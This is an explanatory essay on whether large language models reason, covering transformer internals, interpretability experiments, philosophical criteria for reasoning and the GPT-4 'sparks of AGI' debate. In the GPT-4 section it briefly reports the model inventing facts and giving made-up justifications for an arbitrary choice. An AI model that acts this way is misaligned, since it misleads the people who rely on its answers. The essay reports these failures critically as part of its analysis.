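# Testing whether large language models reason: evidence from behaviour, evidence from inside the model, and the "sparks of general intelligence" dispute

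## What is being tested, and the two ways of testing it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. People use them to write software, check proofs and answer questions that a person would have to think about. Researchers disagree about whether the process that produces the answers amounts to reasoning.

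Researchers can test whether a model reasons in two ways. They can give it problems and mark its answers, and they can examine the computation that produces those answers. The second is possible because a model is a very large file of numbers run on ordinary hardware, so anyone who has the file can record or change each quantity the model computes on the way to an answer. The two methods might lead to different verdicts, and understanding why requires a rough idea of what happens between the question and the answer.

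### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. The model then looks up a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and all later computation starts from these embeddings.

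The lists next pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the list at a given token; it computes an update and adds it on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $f$ are the updates from the layer's two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The running sum has a name, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output to the sum, and whatever one layer has added stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. So an intermediate result can sit in the stream,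 affect the answer, and never appear in the text.

Attention is the part that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has a number of attention heads working side by side. A head scores how relevant each token so far is to the current one, converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds at those tokens to the current token's stream:

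$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V h_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head picks up and the form in which it passes that information on. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose list may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can add information from that word, and the traces of the animal can fade. The feed-forward network, by contrast, works on each token's list separately.

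After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final list at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and the model does one for every token it writes.

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer and token while processing an input, and they differ with every input. The model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) is fairly typical of recent ones. It has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and 250 billion weights, of which about 15 billion are used for any one token. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers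 at each layer and token, so a ten-token prompt produces about two million values in the residual stream alone.

Some new models do not follow the plain sum exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a residual stream several times wider than usual. The stream consists of parallel strands, which the model mixes at each layer before adding the update. The model still has layers, attention and a shared stream, but methods that assume the stream is a simple running total may need adapting.

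### What training settles and what it leaves open

A training program, rather than a person, sets the model's weights. In the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token in an existing document, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens for the larger version of V4. Developers then train the model on worked examples, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the program adjusts the weights to make good answers more probable. In mathematics, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

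All of this specifies a task and a way of scoring it, but not a method for doing it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do, because the models learned their own strategies in training.

Very small transformers trained on the same task, next-token prediction, can learn different ways of doing it. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without feed-forward networks and varied the number of layers. A model with no layers can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"). A model with one attention layer can also learn how a token somewhere earlier in the text changes what is likely to follow the current one. In two-layer models, some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and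 copy whatever came after it, which works even for sequences the model has never seen.

Sceptics often argue from what a language model was trained to do to how it works. If a model only learned to predict the next word, the argument goes, it must work by something like word statistics. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the argument before rejecting it. On this view, a language model is an enormous n-gram model, a program that counts how often "The best pet is a" is followed by "dog" and how often by "cat". Such a model is close to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table. Keller and Eisenmann reply with an analogy to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has still produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

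The analogy seems right, but it shows only that a simple objective can produce a sophisticated method, not that it has done so in a given model on a given question. Beckmann and Queloz themselves think that crude and sophisticated mechanisms operate side by side in the same model, and that the useful question is which of them handles the task at hand. If they are right, "do language models reason?" is too broad to have an answer, and researchers have to ask whether a particular model reasons on a particular task.

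### Two routes to "Austin"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person who gave that answer would probably have thought of Texas first.

The model could have done something similar. One layer, processing the token "Dallas", could have added a signal for Texas to the residual stream, and a later layer could have combined that signal with "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". But the model could also have used a simpler method that skips Texas. Dallas and Austin appear together in a great deal of text, and the training data may even have contained this exact question, so the weights might hold a direct association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

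Both routes produce the same word, so nobody can tell from the answer which one the model took. Asking about more cities helps somewhat. If the model also answers Sacramento for Oakland, and gets the right capital for a few hundred other cities, it has probably not memorised each question, though a stored link between every sizeable city and its state capital would produce the same answers. A better test would use cases where the two routes should give different answers, such as a village that hardly appears in any document, or a story in which Texas has moved its capital to Waco. Such tests can make one explanation much less plausible than another, but the tester still has to infer the mechanism, and a model using a shortcut the tester did not think of may also pass.

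Behavioural, or black-box, evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. Inner, or white-box, interpretability instead studies the model's activations and weights to find out what it represents and which algorithms it runs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation in causal detail. Elhage and colleagues compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

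In the Dallas case, an investigator would look for activations that carry information about Texas. These might be present without contributing to the answer, so the investigator would then intervene by changing an internal state to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If "Austin" depends on the Texas activations, replacing them with those for California should produce "Sacramento", whereas a direct link from Dallas to Austin should be unaffected. Lindsey and colleagues ran this experiment and concluded that the model used both the route through Texas and the direct link at once.

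Anyone who has a language model's weights can inspect everything inside it, so the term "black box" can mislead. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers can read every artificial neuron in a model exactly, whereas a single measured point in brain imaging averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean, which takes a lot of effort. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human work per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. Anyone can question a model through its public interface, but only people with the weights can examine its insides. Outside researchers can therefore study the inside of DeepSeek-V4, which is free to download, but work on the inside of Claude has to come from Anthropic or be done with its help.

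### When the model writes out its steps

With the Dallas prompt, the model answers immediately, so any intermediate steps it takes happen before the first word of the answer. A model can also write out intermediate text before its final answer, which is called a chain of thought. For the same question, it might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and then give its answer.

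The extra text can extend the model's computation. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token that the next pass takes as input. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering can therefore carry out a far longer sequence of dependent steps than one that answers at once.

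A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released an early and influential one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. The name describes the training and the format of the output, and does not establish that the model reasons in the relevant sense.

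A chain of thought is output, so it belongs with the behavioural evidence, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings. The model produces each word of it through forward passes, just as it produced "Austin". Rewarding correct final answers does not require the written steps to be the ones that led to the answer. Some developers also reward individual steps, but the grader judges the text of those steps, not the activations that produced them. Faithfulness is the usual term for the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

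### The dispute over GPT-4, and what has changed since

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued, from GPT-4's answers to a wide range of novel tasks, that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. In January 2024 the philosopher Alex Grzankowski replied in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that answers alone cannot establish this, because it matters how a system produces them, and that researchers should look inside. GPT-4 answered more or less directly and made mistakes a student could spot. The behavioural evidence has since become much stronger. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic says in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof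 of that theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude's achievement was to translate it into a form that a computer can verify, which is still far harder than naming a state capital. Such performance makes it harder to suppose that the models merely repeat stored answers. Grzankowski's demand has also become harder to meet, because the computation he wants explained now extends over long chains of thought, and the methods for looking inside models have had their clearest successes on single short prompts.

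## Deciding what would count as reasoning

Grzankowski wants researchers to look inside language models, but the numbers they find there are not labelled as reasoning or as something else. Researchers first have to decide what they would accept as reasoning, whether they look inside a model or only mark its answers. Philosophers have worked on this largely through cases in which a person, an animal or a machine gives the right answers but does not seem to be doing what those answers suggest.

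### Right answers from the wrong process

Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in the early twentieth century for appearing to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. According to Grzankowski, a team of investigators questioned him with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with different people asking, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was picking up small cues that people gave unintentionally, which is why many experimenters who work with animals now hide the tester's face.

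The horse Clever Hans was fairly flexible, since he could apparently handle any sum his questioner could do, but he was responding to people rather than numbers. Whether something counts as reasoning therefore depends partly on the process that produces the answers. Investigators worked out what Hans was doing by varying the conditions and watching him, so discovering the process does not always require looking inside.

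In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching one batch with another. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he produces replies that a Chinese speaker outside finds perfectly sensible, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property that makes a thought or word be about something.

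Grzankowski draws a weaker conclusion from the Chinese room than Searle did. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle held that only brains, and machines with causal powers equivalent to a brain's, could think. If he is right, finding the exact algorithm that a language model runs would give no evidence that it thinks, because no algorithm is sufficient for thinking. Grzankowski instead asks what the room lacks. In his version, the person inside works from tables and a flowchart. The room cannot go beyond its tables, and nothing in it responds to what the symbols mean.

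A real person in Searle's room would be slow, and having an intelligent human inside confuses the matter. The machine Block imagined in 1981 avoids both problems. Block assumed that only finitely many sentences can sensibly open a conversation or follow at each later turn. A programmer could then, in principle, store every sensible conversation, and the machine would find one that matches the exchange so far and print its next line. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, but like Searle's room, it has neither flexibility nor sensitivity to meaning.

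Actual language models cannot work this way throughout. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that models have a limited capacity to memorise and that they produce text absent from their training data. Solar Open 2, for example, has 250 billion weights, while its vocabulary allows about $10^{53}$ strings of ten tokens. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones almost certainly far outnumber the weights.

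Someone defending language models could therefore say that the room and Block's machine fail because they lack flexibility, which the models have. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 octopus thought experiment challenges this reply. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. The octopus follows no script and keeps learning, so it is flexible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

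Bender and Koller judged that the octopus probably does not grasp that the signals have meanings or serve to communicate. Grzankowski thinks this standard is too strict, because it comes close to requiring that something already be an intelligent language user in order to count as one. He instead requires that a system handle its signals at least partly because of what they mean.

He does not think predicting tokens disqualifies a system. According to one theory of human vision, the brain sees by minimising the errors in its predictions. Even if that theory is true, people still see cups, and it would be odd to say they merely minimise errors. In the same way, predicting the next word might be a way of understanding language. The octopus is a worrying comparison because it seems only to predict.

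### How a state could have effects because of its meaning

It is not obvious how a meaning could cause anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means "love". The pitch breaks the glass, which would shatter even if the word meant something else. Symbols in a computer seem to work in much the same way, since the circuits respond to voltages and not to what the voltages stand for.

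Dretske's account of representation, as Grzankowski uses it, involves an internal state S, a feature F of the surroundings and an activity A. If S is reliably correlated with F, then S indicates F. This is a weak condition, since even a puddle indicates rain. For S to represent F, the system must also have come to use S to trigger A, and must have done so because S indicates F.

Suppose a certain brain state reliably occurs in an animal when ripe fruit hangs overhead. An animal that raises its arm when it is in this state gets to eat, so over time the state comes to trigger the arm movement. The link exists because the state occurred when fruit was present. On Dretske's account, the state now represents fruit, and what it represents is part of why the animal raises its arm.

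Dretske used a thermostat to explain what kind of reason this is. An engineer places a strip made of two metals between two wires. When the room cools, the strip bends, closes the circuit and turns on the boiler. Dretske called this the triggering cause, and it explains why the boiler has just come on. What he called the structuring cause explains why a bending strip turns on a boiler at all. The engineer wanted a switch that responds to temperature and chose the strip because its shape varies with temperature. Only the second explanation refers to what the strip indicates.

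Nobody believes that a thermostat can think, and its strip represents temperature only because an engineer gave it that job. Grzankowski makes a similar point about an ordinary computer, in which eight bits can mean "load address 3" because a designer built the machine to treat them that way. The animal's brain state became linked to the arm through learning in the individual and adaptation in the species, without a designer, so it has its meaning whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers call this original intentionality.

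Language models might have it too, because training resembles the animal's learning more than the engineer's design. In the Dallas example, S would be the pattern of activations for Texas, F would be the text being about Texas, and A would be raising the score of "Austin". No programmer linked the pattern to that output. If training strengthened the link because the pattern tended to occur when the text was about Texas and using it improved the model's predictions, the pattern meets Dretske's conditions. Grzankowski argues that this is possible in principle and thinks it may already have happened in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in a board game. If the model represents the board and its predictions depend on what it represents, he would count that as a real spark of intelligence.

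### Objections to Dretske's account

A critic can doubt that the strip's meaning helps explain why the boiler comes on. Once the strip is in place, it bends and closes the circuit whatever the engineer had in mind, and a structuring cause seems to explain only how the strip came to be wired in. Grzankowski grants that the account is controversial, but replies with the philosopher James Woodward's idea that a good explanation shows why one thing happened and not another. If the strip had not varied with temperature, the engineer would not have used it and the boiler would not have come on. On that view, a structuring cause is not deeply different from any other cause.

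This reply makes meaning depend on history. If the same weights came together by accident, the resulting model would compute the same things as the trained one and look the same on inspection, but its states would represent nothing. Some philosophers look for alternatives. Millière and Buckner mention one of Buckner's, on which a state represents whatever it would come to indicate better as the system corrects its own errors. The accidental copy is a bigger problem for the theory than for a tester, because every real language model has a training history.

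Testers have to work out what a state represents. Flies set off a state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. A real representation can be wrong, but if the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and the frog never makes a mistake. Millière and Buckner explain that the usual remedy is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution or learning selected the state for detecting flies, so the frog errs when a bee sets it off.

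A history of selection can still leave several candidates for what a state represents, such as flies, small moving shadows or food. The pattern in the Dallas case might likewise stand for Texas, or for something broader like the American South. Grzankowski thinks better experiments can narrow the options, as they have for toads. He cites work on Othello-GPT, in which researchers first looked for "black" and "white" discs inside the model and later found that "mine" and "yours" fitted better.

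Representing something also falls well short of reasoning about it. Grzankowski says that he has no necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. Some authors set a stricter standard even for representation. On one view that Millière and Buckner describe, a state counts as a representation only if the system can use it in deliberate planning or imagination, when the thing represented is not there to trigger it. Dretske's account therefore supplies at most one ingredient of reasoning.

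### What a model without sensors could represent

F is supposed to be a feature of the system's surroundings, but a model that only reads text has never encountered Texas, only tokens. Grzankowski raises this problem in a footnote and leaves it for later work. The model's states might get their meaning from the sentences it reads, which people wrote about real places, though it is not obvious that the model uses that meaning. Feedback during training might connect the states to the world, but the model does not share the intentions of the people who give the feedback. A third option is that a state's meaning consists in its relations to other states alone.

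Millière and Buckner think the training text arguably supplies the correlation between a model's internal states and the world. Texas affected what people wrote, which in turn shaped the model. It is harder to show that any state has the function of tracking Texas. Training on next-token prediction reinforces states that improve guesses about words, so their function may be only to track words. In earlier work with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, Millière proposed that later training can change this. When developers train a model on human preferences, they reward factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. If so, giving a model a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to represent the world, because representation depends on what the training rewarded.

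Other philosophers are unconvinced. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, cited by Millière and Buckner, argue that language models can at best think about words. They say that a conclusion about bananas does not follow from premises about how often the word "bananas" occurs, and that a system that kept making that inference would be too irrational to count as thinking about bananas.

This dispute matters less for the many tests of reasoning that use problems text can specify completely, such as arithmetic problems, board game positions and puzzles with invented rules. A person solving one of these needs their eyes only to read it. A model's lack of sensors matters more when the claim is that it reasons about physical events or other things that text describes only in part.

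### Judging by the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs, desires and intentions best explain its behaviour, regardless of how it works inside. Philosophers associate this view above all with Daniel Dennett. If the most practical way to predict a chess program's moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen, then on this view it does want to protect it.

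Millière and Buckner describe a strong, related argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. People are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and they mean it literally when they say that language models answer questions. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so whatever justifies people in saying that a model answered also justifies them in crediting it with beliefs and intentions, even without evidence about its activations.

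Block designed his machine as a counterexample to purely behavioural tests. It is stipulated to converse as well as a person, so attributing beliefs to it would seem to explain its conversation as well as attributing beliefs to a person explains theirs. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or can count facts about the lookup table among the things that need explaining, which makes the machine's internal workings relevant again. A sceptic can also treat talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

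Interpretationism does not automatically support attributing beliefs to models. A model may affirm a claim under one wording of a prompt and deny it under another. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein see this instability as a challenge to the idea that models have stable belief-like states. It also makes it harder for an interpretationist to attribute beliefs to a model, because no single set of beliefs would explain the answers very well.

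### What makes a step an inference

A person can come to believe two premises and then a conclusion without inferring it, for instance if a hypnotist planted her belief in the conclusion just after she had formed the first two beliefs. Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition" (2014) excludes such cases by requiring that she take her premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

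Whether a language model could meet the condition depends on what "taking" involves. On demanding accounts, a reasoner revises her beliefs or intentions in light of other beliefs or intentions that she treats as reasons. Millière and Buckner note that, on such accounts, language models do not reason if they have no beliefs, whatever they write and however they compute it. Writing "therefore" would not show that a model meets the condition, since a lookup table can print the same word.

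Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think such accounts over-intellectualise reasoning, because they leave out much of what animals do and what people do unconsciously. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the subject. A tester can apply this distinction without first settling whether a model has beliefs. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is using the first kind, since the association is useful for nothing else. *Modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is an example of the second and applies equally to cats and interest rates.

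Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, on which the inputs must have a sentence-like structure and the rule must be a logical one that preserves truth. Buckner is less demanding and would accept flexible categorisation over map-like representations, guided by rules of thumb that suit the environment. To meet his standard, a language model would need general procedures sensitive to the structure of its internal states, not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

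The Dallas example poses a problem for these views, because going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin could be two learned associations in a row, each as specific as the one about the cat. The route would look more like inference if the model had a general way of feeding the result of one lookup into another, which worked for authors and their birthplaces as well as for cities and states. A tester therefore has to count the intermediate steps and also find out how widely the model can use them.

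Requiring that reasoning be unaffected by content would be a mistake, because it would exclude much human reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which people more readily accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a criterion for understanding, which they distinguish from abstract, general-purpose reasoning. On their view, understanding something means grasping how things connect. They describe three tiers of understanding and what would be evidence for each inside a model.

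The lowest tier is having concepts, which connect the many ways one thing can appear. The evidence is a feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to some property. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in different languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature helps produce the output rather than merely accompanying it.

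The second tier concerns states of the world. A model at this tier links its concepts in ways that reflect facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and it may also track facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the highest tier, a model has grasped a principle and uses a compact procedure in place of a collection of stored facts. The main example is a tiny transformer that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, which works like adding hours on a clock. It first memorised the sums it had seen and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the new sums right, and researchers found that it had learned a general method.

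The top tier differs from Shea's test. Some attention heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token. This procedure works for any content, but Beckmann and Queloz do not count it because it does not connect facts. They also distinguish principles that a model acquired in training from the ability to find a new one while working on an unfamiliar problem. The tiny transformer is evidence only of principles acquired in training, because its weights no longer change.

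Beckmann and Queloz's framework rests on a fairly generous idea of what a concept is, and they say that the Golden Gate feature is comparable to human concepts on at least some theories. Someone who thinks that understanding requires beliefs or experience will not accept that having such a feature amounts to understanding, but can still use the tiers to describe what is inside the model.

### Two arguments about the word "reasoning"

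Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit transformers. Most of the definitions he collects describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that maps each input to a probability distribution over outputs. Here the input is a context of limited length and the output is the next token. Training brings these distributions closer to the patterns in the data but does not enforce logical consistency. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the training text. Højer would call the process "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

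He also proposes two measurements. For the first, take a group $T$ of changes to the input that preserve its logic, such as rewording. A model is approximately invariant if, for every change $t$ in the group,

$$d_{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. The smaller $\epsilon_T$ is, the less the irrelevant change affects the model. For the second, take a rule $r$, such as *modus ponens*, that leads from $x$ to a conclusion $y$. The model should satisfy

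$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

with $\delta_r$ close to zero, and should continue to do so when the input changes in the ways that $T$ allows.

Højer's main argument seems too broad. A proof checker that reads a text of limited length and prints "valid" or "invalid" is also a Markov kernel, one that puts all the probability on a single output, and so is Block's machine. Calling a system a Markov kernel describes its output for each input but not how it computes that output, which is what people disagree about. Judging a system's method by its training objective is also what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Højer is right, though, that training does not guarantee consistency, so researchers have to measure it.

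His measurements have to be used carefully. If a tester changes the names in a puzzle, the correct answer may change from "Anna" to "Maria", so the tester has to translate the names back before comparing the distributions. When several conclusions follow from the same premises, they cannot all have a probability close to one, so the tester has to ask for a particular conclusion in the prompt.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, though they too deny that reasoning models understand things in the demanding philosophical sense. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. By imitating a person thinking aloud, using what it has written and correcting some of its mistakes, a reasoning model can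 reach results it could not have produced immediately. The general idea is that some simulations are instances of the thing they simulate, as when a simulated addition still gives the sum.

Kempt and Lavie support this by comparing the models to people, who learn to reason partly by copying others as children and use many shortcuts as adults without understanding the principle behind them. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle, that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that the models lack common sense and contact with the world. They also think that calling the models "stochastic parrots", a term from a 2021 paper by Bender and others, has become misleading, since parrots do not learn from their own utterances.

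Kempt and Lavie's definition depends heavily on the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity". Block's machine could store worked solutions, complete with false starts and corrections, and print them on request. To exclude it, Kempt and Lavie need the written steps to contribute to the answer, and they believe the steps do so in reasoning models. There is some empirical evidence against this. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on steps that were invalid or made no sense. So even a behavioural definition of reasoning can depend on whether a chain of thought is faithful.

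### What each criterion tells a tester to look for

A tester does not need a complete definition of reasoning. Grzankowski proposes naming a process that would be enough for competence at a particular task, then checking whether the model carries it out. Suppose the model has to complete a story in which John and Mary go shopping and John gives some milk to somebody. One competent way to arrive at "Mary" is to use the information that John is the giver and that people do not usually give things to themselves. Picking whichever name has appeared only once also produces "Mary", but Grzankowski would not count that as competent.

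It helps to choose the criterion before seeing the results, because the same result can pass one and fail another. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found both a route through Texas and a direct link to "Austin". The value of that finding depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | What to look for | What the Dallas finding is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's account | A state that goes along with a feature, affects the output, and came to do so in training because of that correlation | The Texas activations are a good candidate |
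| Interpretationism | Answers that one set of beliefs explains across many questions and wordings | Little by itself; consistent answers about geography would count for more, by either route |
| Boghossian's condition | Signs that the model takes the premises to support the conclusion and answers for that reason | Almost nothing, unless the tester already accepts that models have beliefs |
| Shea's distinction | A procedure that works in the same way whatever the subject | The direct link fails; the route through Texas needs testing on other subjects |
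| Beckmann and Queloz's tiers | Features for concepts, links between them for facts, compact procedures for principles | Evidence for the first two tiers |
| Højer's invariances | Probabilities that stay stable when the wording changes and the logic does not | Nothing until the tester varies the prompt |
| Kempt and Lavie's definition | Written steps that the model uses and can correct | Nothing either way, since the model answered without writing any steps |

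## The claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence

Bubeck and his colleagues tested GPT-4 for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means a machine whose mental abilities are about as broad as a person's. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, they published a paper of some 150 pages arguing that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

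Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft researchers had access to GPT-4 before the public did. According to a *New York Times* article that the *Khaleej Times* republished, Microsoft was the first major technology company to release a paper making such a bold claim.

### How the researchers tested GPT-4

The researchers, as quoted by Grzankowski, said that a key measure of intelligence is the ability to combine information from different fields and apply knowledge and skills in new contexts. In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck said that intelligence is hard to define but that people recognise it when they see it. A search engine can answer difficult questions, but he did not think anyone would call it intelligent. GPT-4 seemed different to him because it could explain and discuss its answers.

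Bubeck and his colleagues distrusted the usual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI systems, because the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a collection of tests from Google, had hidden a code in it to help detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The benchmarks were also too easy for the model. So the researchers made up their own tasks, drawing on psychologists' work on intelligence, and followed up on GPT-4's answers in conversation.

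In the best-known example, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The drawing was imperfect and rather abstract, but it had a unicorn's defining parts, including the horn. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and concluded that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which the model did. This follow-up seems more informative than the original drawing, because the model had to work out what was missing from an altered program.

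Another puzzle was meant to require some grasp of the physical world. The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would be stable. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top of them. The answer is clever, and it startled the researchers, but one puzzle gives little idea of how the model would do on similar ones.

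Other tasks combined subjects that rarely go together. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi asks his wife to support an electron for president of the United States. These tasks fit the researchers' idea of intelligence well, but the proof is ancient and appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 only had to put it into rhyme.

The researchers drew one of their boldest conclusions from a conversation about undergraduate mathematics, which they said showed "profound understanding" of the concepts. GPT-4 got one expression wrong, but they judged from the rest of the conversation that it had not misunderstood anything. If correct answers show understanding and wrong ones are only slips, it is hard to see what GPT-4 could have written that would have counted as evidence against understanding. A teacher might make the same judgement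 about a good student, but teachers know from experience what slips students make when they understand the material, and nobody had comparable experience with GPT-4.

The researchers also recorded failures. In Bubeck's favourite example, he gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which single digit to change to alter the total in a particular way. A person would try a few digits and see what happened, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and then gave a justification for it. Bubeck thought that the model could not plan ahead, and that once it had written a mistake it continued as if the mistake were true. It could solve some Olympiad-level problems and still get a simple addition wrong. It also made up facts, such as the gate where travellers could find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

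Bubeck considered memory and learning the two most important things GPT-4 lacked. It remembered nothing between sessions, and people could not easily teach it new concepts. The researchers admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, said they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They settled on "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

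### Do tests for children and animals work on a language model?

Grzankowski's first objection concerns the tests the researchers borrowed from psychology. One of these, the false-belief test, checks whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. A psychologist might show the child a model kitchen in which someone moves the cookies while a character is out of the room, then ask where the character will look for them. A child who points to where the cookies were before seems to understand that the character has a false belief.

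The psychologist relies on more than the pointing. Adults pass such tests by thinking about what the character knows. Evolutionary biology gives good reason to expect children's brains to work much like adults', and direct examination of brains supports this. The best explanation is therefore that the child is thinking too. Grzankowski says that people reason similarly about a crow that bends a straw to get food out of a bottle. They can change the task to see how flexible the crow is, but they also know its brain resembles a human brain in relevant ways.

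None of this background knowledge applies to GPT-4. It runs on silicon, and its training data included far more text than any child could read. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence of thinking for GPT-4 than for the child. Grzankowski thinks that GPT-4 might still have a kind of intelligence quite unlike a person's, but that researchers would need tests designed to detect that kind, or to detect intelligence in general.

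Bubeck had already conceded part of this. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the website that offered it. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4. The interviews rely on assumptions that are true of people, such as that a candidate will remember tomorrow what she did today. Bubeck proposed finding new ways to test behaviour, while Grzankowski also wants to know about the process behind it.

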